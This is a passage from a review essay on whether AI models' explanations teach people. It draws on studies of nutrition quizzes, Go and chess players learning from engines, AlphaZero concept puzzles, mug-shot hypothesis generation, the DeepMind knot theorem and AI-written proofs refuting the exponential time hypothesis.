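| The reason shows where to look in a medical image | He and colleagues' novices, Ellenrieder and colleagues' radiologists | The novices may have learned from the AI's estimates and not from the highlights, and the two studies used different tasks |
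| The model gives hints instead of solutions | Bastani and colleagues' students | Hints mostly prevented a loss |

In the cases where people learned, the explanation contained something they lacked and could use again, such as a fact about food, the difference between two exercises or where to look on a scan. Effort alone does not explain this pattern. People in the second nutrition experiment had to do the extra work of answering first but learned no more as a result, while novices reading CT scans learned even though they could see the AI's estimate. Withholding the answer may help mainly because it gives people a reason to take in the information in the explanation.

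Little is known about how long any of this lasts. The nutrition and exercise experiments tested people in the same sitting, when they could still remember what they had read. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes a much harder test, in which people judge new claims on topics they have not practised, months later and without the assistant. The Norwegian endoscopists worked for months after losing their AI, but it had never given them reasons. To test whether explanations leave lasting skill, an experiment could give some doctors a model's answers and others the same answers with explanations, then compare how well the two groups read new scans several months after losing the model.

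## Whether answers alone teach as much

Doctors who practised with only a model's answers might read new scans as well as doctors who had also seen its reasons, since people learn to catch a ball or recognise a friend's voice without anyone explaining how. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to models in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They argue that an AI does not yet explain why one choice leads to a better result than another, but it can show whether a choice was good or poor. In their view, people who compare their choices with the AI's often enough can then correct their judgement.

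If this view is right, people should improve whenever they get plenty of good answers, and reasons should add little. Board games are a good test because the best programs play far better than any person and databases record every move of professional games. Professionals can't use programs during matches, so better play in a match reflects skill they have without a program, though they still use programs between matches.

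### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study the games it had played but could not use the program itself. Leela Zero, a free program built on the methods of AlphaGo's successor, became available in October 2017. For any position, it displays several candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning after each one, and the predicted moves that follow.

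Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the time between these two events to study what players had learned from. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. For each one, they had Leela Zero choose a move in the same position and then calculated:

gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

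The average gap was 3.5 percentage points. It hardly shrank while only AlphaGo's games were public. After Leela Zero's release, it shrank markedly, but only in each player's first 50 moves of a game.

South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where players had little access to Go programs. Players who were serving showed no such improvement, so a general improvement across the sport is a less likely explanation. But they also had little time to practise and could enter at most one tournament a month, so their lack of access to the programs may not fully explain the difference.

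Choi and colleagues date the improvement earlier, to February 2017, when an update gave an older program, Leela, a learning method like AlphaGo's. They analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played from 2015 to 2019 by professionals from several countries. Before the update, the average move was 2.47 points worse than the best available, and afterwards this gap fell by about 0.76 points, or 30%.

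The two dates can be reconciled. Choi and colleagues estimate that the gain was only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the update and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter after that, so most of it also came after Leela Zero's release. In both studies, AlphaGo's public games did little for professional play, which improved once players could run strong programs themselves.

### Reasons or just more answers

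Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its actions. By "reasoning" they mean the candidate moves, the chances of winning and the expected continuations. Leela Zero gave no reasons in words, so the finding is not strong support for verbal explanations.

The release of Leela Zero also gave players far more answers than AlphaGo's games had. A published game shows one move for each position that arose in it. With Leela Zero, players could enter any position, including one from a match they had just lost, and see what the program would have played. The release therefore changed the number and relevance of players' answers at the same time as it added information about each move.

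The added information works rather like an explanation. Suppose a player wants to know why the program rates a move in the corner above the move she would have made along the side. She tries her own move on the screen and sees the chance of winning drop from 55% to 48%, along with the reply that causes the drop. She has now put together a contrastive explanation herself, with her own move as the foil, by asking for more answers.

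Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, has described learning both from a program's evaluations alone and from thinking about the reasons for its moves. In an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, he said that players used to replay their games together and discuss which moves were mistakes, but that this became "almost meaningless" once programs could show the chance of winning after every move. If the chance falls from 60% to 40%, the move was an error. That fits the view that good feedback can replace spoken reasons. But Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports that he studies with the program KataGo every morning, and quotes him as saying, "I constantly think about why AI chose a move". The stronger students in the early research on self-explanation also supplied the reasons themselves.

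For players to improve, the program's answers had to be better than their own. More practice against a computer does not explain the improvement, since Choi and colleagues found none after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best professionals.

A researcher could test how much the extra information matters by giving one group of students a program that shows only its best move, a second group one that also shows the chances of winning, and a third group one that adds the continuations. The historical data can't separate the effects of these, because Leela Zero provided them all at once.

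### Whether players copied or understood

Choi and colleagues also found that players chose the program's top-rated move more often after February 2017. They take this as proof of learning, but memorising the program's openings would have the same effect. Since a program scores the moves, anyone who copies its choices will score well.

Younger players, who probably used the programs more, improved more than older ones. Their share of wins against older players also rose from 53.1% to 58.5%, so the improvement was not just a product of the scoring. This makes the gain in skill more credible, although memorising an opening can also help a player win.

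Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the memorisation theory directly in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used KataGo to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence that had not appeared earlier in their data. Before the new programs, these moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they were only about 0.1 points worse.

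When the researchers removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement, which would not be expected if players had only memorised the best moves. Players' moves just after an opponent departed from the program's best line also improved, although a player who had memorised only that line would have had nothing to copy. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before. To check whether players' new sequences came from the program, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games the AI had played against itself, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

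These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they don't rule out looser copying. Programs display several good moves, so a player could learn the second-best one and still count as disagreeing with KataGo. They also display good replies to an opponent's mistakes, and a player could learn these too. A board position can also be new as a whole but contain a corner pattern the player has studied many times. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation.

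The improvement was also smaller later in each game. The 2021 study found no improvement after each player's first 50 moves. In Choi and colleagues' data, younger players' extra gain was 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves of the game but 0.050 over the first 180, which implies an average of about 0.02 points a move after the thirtieth. These players improved most in the opening, where similar situations recur, whereas someone who had absorbed the program's general judgement of positions should play better throughout.

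Players' accounts suggest that their understanding is partial. towforce's forum post *Article* (2026) quotes a magazine report that even top players do not understand all of the AI's moves. One of them said that it seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension", and Lee Sedol, who has retired, compared copying its moves to using an answer key. A reader's comment on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* says that chess players similarly memorise long computer lines and struggle as soon as a game departs from them. This is only one person's impression, but learning from answers does have this limit, because a player who doesn't know what a good move is for won't know when it stops being good.

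### Practising against chess computers

Early chess computers offer a purer test of whether answers alone teach. According to Choi and colleagues, these computers gave players a single move and no further information, whereas a modern Go program suggests three to five moves and gives the chance of winning for each.

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied how chess computers affected tournament players. Shops in Western Europe sold the machines from 1977, but Soviet players had no real access to them until about 1989. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups before, during and after the years when only one had them. The working paper covers more than 50,000 players, and the published version covers over 20,000, according to the Max Planck Institute's summary.

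Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on the Elo scale, where a novice has about 800 points and the world champion nearly 2,900. An 11-point advantage over an otherwise equal opponent raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. The western players' advantage appeared after 1977 and disappeared after 1989, as expected if the computers caused it. The 11-point gain is an average over everyone in a region, including people who never bought a computer, so those who trained with one probably gained more.

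Only players weaker than the best computer on sale benefited. The benefit was larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. The computers seem to have helped mainly as practice opponents, which let people practise more and see good replies to their moves.

Practicing against a computer taught players some chess skills but not others. Part of the skill of chess is noticing and exploiting an opponent's blunders, which people make but computers rarely do. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to computers were worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Their training had included few examples, and the computers could not describe what a blunder looks like.

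The evidence for elite chess players is less clear. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024), an analysis of more than 11.6 million decisions, describes marked improvements in the late 1990s, when personal computers and the internet spread, and again in the late 2010s, when engines based on neural networks arrived. But the paper's abstract says that decisions mostly improved steadily over four decades, with no distinct periods of rapid improvement, and that only the youngest top players gained markedly in the late 1990s. Chess professionals had used strong programs for many years before the newest ones arrived. Go professionals went from having no useful program to having one better than any of them, so a sudden jump would be easier to see in Go.

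### Turning AlphaZero's knowledge into puzzles

In the Go and chess studies, players chose for themselves which of a program's answers to study. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to choose answers that would teach top players something new. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue.

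According to the 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the researchers first looked for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had learned its choice of move near the end of training, so the idea behind that move was likely to be complex.

In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered and rejected. As the network processes a position, its internal units take on a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. They looked for a vector *v* that scores the chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every step:

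minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step *t* of the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ for those at the same step of the rejected line. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most of them to zero, which removes anything unnecessary to the concept. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

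This produced many vectors, most of them useless for teaching. To find the teachable ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They picked a version that chose the same move as the final AlphaZero in less than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A student trained this way improved much more on the concept than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts.

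A second filter kept concepts that seemed new to people. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and recorded the network's activations for each set. They tried to rebuild each concept vector separately from the main patterns in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave a closer reconstruction no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts survived both.

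They turned the surviving concepts into puzzles, each a chess position with AlphaZero's moves as the solution. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the kings usually stand. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen so it can regroup its pieces on the other side.

Four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried again. All four did better the second time. The researchers didn't explain the concept behind the solutions in words, which they thought might require a new vocabulary. They relied on the grandmasters' ability to work out what the examples had in common.

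Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary, and it had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved because they had warmed up or got used to the kind of move AlphaZero favours. A comparison group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as one of the student networks did. The experiment therefore shows that experts can improve after seeing a few well-chosen answers, but not that they learned the concepts the researchers had found.

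The result also doesn't quite support the view that answers are enough. The grandmasters saw only moves, but the researchers had grouped those moves by the idea behind them, which did part of what an explanation does. It is much easier to find an idea in several solutions known to share it than among thousands of games. Whether a concept drawn from a model this way counts as a discovery is a separate question from whether people can learn it.

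### When one right answer is not enough

Ordinary learners with little practice did much worse with answers alone. In *The Role of Explanations in Casual Observational Learning about Nutrition* (2017), Burgermaster, Gajos and colleagues gave 1,315 volunteers a quiz about pairs of meals, much like the one in Gajos and Mamykina's later experiments. Each question depended on one ingredient, which came up again in different meals. For example, people judged whether a latte or coffee with cream had more carbohydrate, and later compared porridge made with milk to porridge made with water.

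After their first answer, people got no feedback, were told whether they were right, were told this and given a dietitian's explanation, or saw the percentage of other people who had chosen each meal. Accuracy stayed at 66% with no feedback. It rose from 67% to 70% when people were told only whether they were right, and from 67% to 74% when they also got the explanation. Seeing other people's choices made no difference.

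Burgermaster and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that feedback on correctness did not teach people by itself. The 3-point gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but in an analysis that adjusted for first answers, people who got this feedback did significantly better on the later question than people who got no feedback. People given the explanation still learned about twice as much. Gajos and Mamykina found a similar advantage for feedback that included a reason.

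In a second experiment, with 556 people, the researchers replaced some of the dietitian's explanations with ones written by other quiz-takers, such as "Peas are high carb". They removed explanations that came with wrong answers but did not check whether the rest were accurate. People learned just as much from these explanations as from the dietitian's. Apparently, a useful explanation in this quiz didn't need to be expert or detailed, as long as it pointed to the right ingredient.

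In principle, the answer alone could teach this. Someone who learns that the latte has more carbohydrate could notice that the drinks differ in milk and cream and draw the right conclusion, but they would have only one example and wouldn't know which difference mattered. Suppose eight ingredients might account for a meal's fat content. One sentence of explanation is enough to identify the right one. Someone who can only ask which of two meals has more fat needs at least three well-chosen comparisons, because each answer can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates. A quiz-taker who gets one comparison, chosen by someone else, will usually still be guessing, whereas a Go player with a program can choose and make dozens of comparisons in an evening.

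People wrote all of these explanations knowing which fact the later question would test. A model's explanation could easily be less helpful, for instance if it listed every ingredient that influenced the prediction.

### Revising a forecast without reasons

Answers alone may make people reconsider even if they don't teach much. Burkart, Robert and Huber, in *Are you sure?* (2020), asked 80 online workers to predict Portuguese school students' final grades, from 0 to 20, using facts such as study time, absences and past failures. Each worker did this for five students, making a prediction, seeing a model's prediction, and then having the chance to revise their own.

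One group got advice from a simple regression model and could see which facts it used. The other three got advice from a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is too complicated for people to follow. One of these three saw only the prediction, another also saw LIME's explanation of it, and the last saw explained examples for three representative students.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first predicts 10, sees a prediction of 14 and changes their answer to 12 has moved halfway and scores 0.5.

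| What people saw | Model's average error | Movement towards the advice | Average error before advice | Average error after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression model, with the facts it used | 4.64 | 0.59 | 6.48 | 5.12 |
| Random forest, prediction only | 2.90 | 0.42 | 6.32 | 4.51 |
| Random forest with LIME | 2.90 | 0.56 | 6.01 | 3.70 |
| Random forest with three explained examples | 2.90 | 0.55 | 6.12 | 3.93 |

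All four groups improved significantly, so people will revise a forecast even when the model gives no reasons. Burkart and colleagues emphasise that people did not rely more on the interpretable model than on the opaque ones. This is true of the random forest when its predictions came with explanations, but people who saw only its prediction moved their forecasts significantly less than every other group. People who also saw an explanation moved theirs about a third further.

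That extra movement was useful because the random forest was fairly accurate, though its users would have done better still by copying it every time. But people moved at least as far towards the regression model, whose average error was 60% larger, so having something to read seems to have mattered more to them than the accuracy of the advice. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations helped anyone judge which predictions to trust. It also doesn't test learning, because people could see a new model prediction each time they revised their own.

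### What lets answers suffice

Go professionals improved without explanations, while people taking the nutrition quiz learned little from being told they were right. Talent and motivation must explain some of the difference, but the professionals also had far better conditions for learning from answers.

A Go program responds within seconds, while the player still remembers why they chose the move. Similar openings recur across games, so a player can test an idea about why a move works and soon find out if it was wrong. Even professionals improved mostly in the opening, where this repetition is most common. The grandmasters learned from fewer examples, but someone had grouped the examples for them, and they could relate them to decades of chess experience.

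The ability to query a program at will may matter most. Professionals closely studied AlphaGo's published games, which contained excellent moves, but their play hardly changed until they could query a program about their own positions. A player who can check what happens after a different move can test a reason for the original move without needing the program to explain it. This only works if the program's answers are reliable. A Go player can assume that the program is right, but someone who practises with a diagnostic model that is wrong in one case in five will learn some of its mistakes.

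Most decisions in medicine and lending offer much less of this. Loan officers get feedback late and usually only on the loans they approve, and a doctor may see few examples of a rare disease in a whole career. For them, a sentence that names the right feature could teach as much as many cases. Models in these fields could still be easier to experiment with than they usually are. If a trainee could cover or shrink a spot on a scan and see how the estimated chance of cancer changed, they would learn much as a Go player does by trying another move.

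## Whether models' reasons have led people to new knowledge

A trainee who covers a spot on a scan and sees the model's estimate fall learns that the model responds to the spot, but radiologists probably already knew that such spots matter. A discovery has to be new to specialists and hold up when tested without the model. It counts in favor of explanations only if an explanation led to it. The chess ideas in AlphaZero's puzzles don't meet these criteria, because nobody put them into words that other players could test.

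### The skin around a lesion

In a well-known medical example, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) saw from saliency maps that a model for classifying skin lesions was using the skin around a lesion as well as the lesion itself. This made sense for pigmented actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch that develops on skin damaged by years of sun. The researchers then taught medical students to look at the surrounding skin, and the students recognised the condition more often.

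The students gained a skill they could use without the model. This is harder to call a discovery, because dermatologists already knew that actinic keratoses grow on sun-damaged skin. The maps showed teachers a familiar fact that students were neglecting. The lesson may have helped partly by bringing the diagnosis to mind, since people who have just heard about a condition tend to name it more often, whether or not they are right.

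The researchers also had to do most of the interpretation themselves. A heat map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which feature there matters. The edge of a photograph may contain sun damage, a ruler, an ink mark or a shadow from the lens, and the map could look much the same in each case. Sun damage was a sensible interpretation because dermatologists could explain why it would matter. Someone without that knowledge could easily have mistaken a quirk of the photographs for a fact about skin.

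*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* compared a melanoma model's maps with the features that dermatologists use, and found significant agreement, especially for Grad-CAM. That agreement is a reason to trust the model, but it can't reveal a new sign of melanoma. A new sign would show up as a disagreement, but so would the model's reliance on something irrelevant, such as a ruler in the image.

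### What judges respond to in a face

A study of American judges gives stronger evidence that people can get a new hypothesis from an explanation. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial or release them, and by law this should depend on the risk the defendant poses. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict the judge's decision. A version that used only the defendant's mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in those decisions.

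When Ludwig and Mullainathan ranked defendants by this model's predictions, the jailing rates of the top and bottom quarters differed by 20.4 percentage points. The rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points. They stress that the photograph predicts the judge's decision, not the defendant's behavior.

The researchers first checked whether the model was only picking up factors that were already known. Age, gender, race, skin colour and facial features that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, together explained 22.3% of the variation in its predictions. The researchers also paid people to guess from the mug shots whom the judge would jail. These guesses were only modestly better than chance, and the model kept much of its predictive power after the researchers accounted for them.

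The predictions had shown that something in the face mattered, but not what it was. To find out, the researchers used a second model to alter a face just enough to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. This produced pairs of artificial faces that were otherwise as similar as possible, and each pair works as a contrastive explanation in pictures. Comparing real photographs would not have helped much, because two people's faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with jail.

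Online workers then guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, with a reward for accuracy and feedback on their answers. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. Afterwards they described the difference in their own words, and many named the same feature, which the researchers call "well-groomed". The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and people consistently named a second feature, "heavy-faced".

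A separate group rated real mug shots for each feature. Their ratings were related to both the model's predictions and the judges' decisions. Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the most heavy-faced. Anyone with photographs, raters and court records could repeat this check without the model. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in social science, notes that both hypotheses held up on data the researchers had set aside. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

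Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether grooming and face shape themselves affect judges' decisions. An untidy defendant might have other problems that a judge can see in court. The features did not seem to be proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. In a laboratory experiment, people playing the judge were also more likely to detain defendants whose photographs the researchers had altered to look less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. But these people were not judges, and altering a face to look better groomed may change other things about it.

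The researchers left the interpretation of the altered faces to independent workers, who agreed with one another, and had a second group do the ratings. They wanted to avoid what they call the Rorschach test problem, in which an ambiguous picture, like an ink blot, may only bring out ideas the viewer already had. Tschandl and colleagues interpreted their maps without these safeguards, though the students' improvement gave their interpretation some support.

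### Discoveries that start from answers

Researchers can also get hypotheses from a model without any explanation from it. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang trained a model to predict how people play simple strategic games, and it outperformed the leading economic theories. They then studied the games where the model was right and the theory was wrong, to see what the theory had missed. They used only the model's answers and worked out the explanations themselves, much as a Go player does when studying a program's moves.

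*From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) uses a predictive model to generate cases that an existing theory cannot explain, so researchers don't have to inspect the model itself. These anomalies show that the theory is incomplete, but someone still has to think of a better one.

These methods need a theory to compare with the model. When no theory exists, as with judges and faces, a list of correct predictions would be much harder to learn from. Explanations may therefore matter most when researchers don't yet know what kind of pattern to look for.

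Other methods draw hypotheses from a model's internal features. A language model represents each passage of text as a long list of numbers that people cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list using a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one passage. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme. *Sparse autoencoders for hypothesis generation*, cited in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), uses these features to generate hypotheses. For example, a researcher who wants to know why people click on some headlines could pick the features that best predict clicks, look at the headlines that activate each one most strongly, and have a person or a language model name what those headlines share.

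With so many features, some will seem to matter by chance. If a researcher tests 2,000 features that have no real connection with clicks, about 100 will pass at the usual 5% level. If the researcher tests those 100 again on new headlines, only about five will pass. This is why *The Measurement Revolution* requires evidence for a hypothesis to come from data that played no part in generating it. The researcher also has to measure the theme as named, because a feature can predict clicks well even when its name describes it badly.

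However, testing on new data from the same source does not protect against shortcuts. A researcher who had concluded that a copyright watermark was a sign of a horse would have seen the same pattern in other photographs from that collection. Only pictures from elsewhere would have exposed the mistake. *The Measurement Revolution* accordingly describes a generated hypothesis as "only the beginning".

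Language models can also propose hypotheses directly, which makes novelty harder to judge. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on their use in economics, shows that researchers can judge how well a model does this only if its training data did not include the test material. If it did, the model may be repeating a published finding, and its hypothesis can pass tests without being new.

### A relation between two descriptions of a knot

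The clearest confirmation comes from mathematics, because a proof shows that a statement is true regardless of how anyone thought of it. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind used feature attributions to find a new theorem about knots.

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the loop is bent or stretched without being cut. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, while others, such as a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected that the two kinds were connected in some undiscovered way.

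They trained a neural network to predict the signature, *σ*, from a large set of geometric invariants. Its accuracy was better than chance, which suggested that the signature and the invariants were connected. They then calculated how sensitive the prediction was to a small change in each input. It was most sensitive to three inputs, all describing a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. One was *λ*, a length along the knot, and the other two were the real and imaginary parts of *μ*, a complex number that describes a trip the short way round the surface. A second network given only these three inputs was almost as accurate as the first.

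The attributions had narrowed the search, but they did not give a formula. The mathematicians found one by defining a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(*K*) = Re(*λ*/*μ*)

Re stands for the real part of a complex number. For a knot called 12a52, *λ* is 27.72 and *μ* is −1.28 + 0.51*i*, so the slope is about −18.6. Its signature is −8, and twice that is −16. The slope is close to twice the signature for a great many knots, and the mathematicians conjectured that the difference could never exceed a limit that depended only on the knot's volume, a measure of the space around it:

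|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂

This conjecture was false, although several large datasets supported it. The full proof in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) shows that it fails when three strands of a knot run in the same direction and are repeatedly twisted together. Each full twist lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers twice the signature by only about 8, so the difference grows by about 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Such knots were evidently too rare in the data to show up, and a researcher relying on the network and the datasets alone would have believed a false statement.

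The mathematicians repaired the conjecture with another geometric quantity that the attributions had ranked highly, the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. They proved that for some constant *c*, every hyperbolic knot (the kind to which this geometry applies) satisfies:

|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

Their proof constructs a surface that has the knot as its edge, limits the surface's complexity, and then uses an older theorem to calculate the signature from the surface. The proof does not use the network. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) uses the case to distinguish discovery from justification. Nobody needs to understand or trust the network to accept the theorem, so its opacity does not matter.

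The explanation's contribution is less certain. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that the role of deep learning in the knot result was small and that "a conventional statistical analysis would probably have sufficed". The formula gives him some support. Because *λ* is always positive, the slope has the same sign as the real part of *μ*, so a simple plot of that real part against the signature would have revealed a pattern. But someone would have had to choose that plot from among many, and nobody had, though mathematicians had studied both kinds of invariant for years.

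Davis also dislikes the phrase "guiding human intuition". In his view, the network mainly showed that many possible conjectures were false and a few were worth studying. A useful explanation does something similar for a microloan evaluator, who learns from it which part of a long file to reread.

The same team's second result, in the field of representation theory, relied more heavily on the network, as Davis acknowledges. A conjecture about 40 years old held that certain polynomials could be calculated from large diagrams called Bruhat intervals, but nobody knew how. A network learned to predict the polynomials from the diagrams. When the researchers examined the parts of each diagram that most affected the network's predictions, they found that one type of connection appeared more often than expected. The network had not received the labels that identify the types, so it could not have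 used them to make its predictions.

The mathematicians worked out why this type mattered, which led them to split each diagram into two simpler pieces and prove that the polynomial can be calculated from these. They also conjectured a more general version that would, if true, settle the old problem, and found no exceptions in about three million diagrams. Such checks can miss exceptions, as happened with the knot conjecture.

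Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where researchers can generate many examples and the pattern shows up in examples small enough to calculate. They describe two successes but don't say how many other problems they tried. Unreported failures wouldn't make a proved theorem less true, but they would make it harder to judge how often inspecting a network is worth the effort. They would matter more in the studies of judges and headlines, because a researcher who tries enough hypotheses will eventually find one that fits by chance.

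### Proofs written by models

By 2026, models were writing complete proofs themselves. A proof is an unusually good explanation in one respect, because it contains the whole reason for the answer and a reader can check every step. Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so they reject an argument for a false statement, however fluent it is.

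The most striking example concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. It asks whether one can set a list of yes-or-no variables so as to meet a set of conditions, each of which involves three of them. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that this is false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow reports that its algorithm takes roughly this many steps:

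2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

The *O* allows for a constant factor. Since log log *n* grows more slowly than √log *n*, the exponent shrinks relative to *n* and eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*.

Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The website hosting the paper lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". So the result was established before people fully understood it, the reverse of what happened with the knots.

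People quickly came to understand the result. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest algorithm. Fortnow advises people who want to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. Simplifying a proof requires knowing which parts are essential, so these proofs are better evidence of learning than agreement with the conclusion would be.

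People also worked out things that the original paper did not state. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result leads to a faster way of simulating a certain kind of theoretical computer. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the proof's settings to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does better than trying every combination. A bare announcement that the hypothesis was false would not have let anyone calculate this. Even the faster of the paper's two versions does no better on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The algorithm therefore changes what computer scientists know about the problem but has no practical use.

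A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs. They seem to have learned from one model's proof with help from another, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from reading the proof and how much from asking questions about it. The same difficulty arises with Go players and their programs.

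### Proofs that people find hard to learn from

This result attracted some of the best people in the field, but most AI-written proofs get much less attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the Lean proof checker, reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code and that three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a mathematics forum, quotes a commentator who found most of the papers hard to read even for experts. The commentator expects people to produce enlightening versions, but thinks this will take time.

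In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose own open problem AI solved calls the proof well written on the surface but short on intuition and full of new notation. To him, it read as if its author had pushed on long after most mathematicians would have looked for a simpler approach. The proof left him unsatisfied. He found it helpful to know which way the problem would turn out, but he could have learned that from the answer alone.

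Henry Yuen had a better experience with an AI's proof. In 2016 he proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games and left the stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says that the AI's proof starts where his paper stopped and uses further techniques to get past the limits of his method. He still expected to need time to digest it, but he knew exactly where his own approach had failed, so he could learn from the new proof what he had been missing. A reader who had never worked on the problem couldn't make that comparison.

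People can also learn less from some results than from others. In May 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply to other problems. The AI used existing tools in a way that was new for this problem, so mathematicians could still learn that those tools are more widely useful than they had thought.

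A Lean check does not help with this. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. On his view, a checked proof that nobody has read leaves a mathematician in much the same position as a doctor with an accurate but unexplained diagnosis. The mathematician can rely on the result, and even build on it, without knowing why it is true.

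The difference is that the reasons are available to anyone willing to work through them. Better writing may reduce that work. The commentator theHigherGeometer quotes says that a colleague asked Claude for a more readable version of one of OpenAI's proofs and got one. Readers would still have to check the new version, or have Lean check it, but they wouldn't have to rely on its style to judge whether it was correct.

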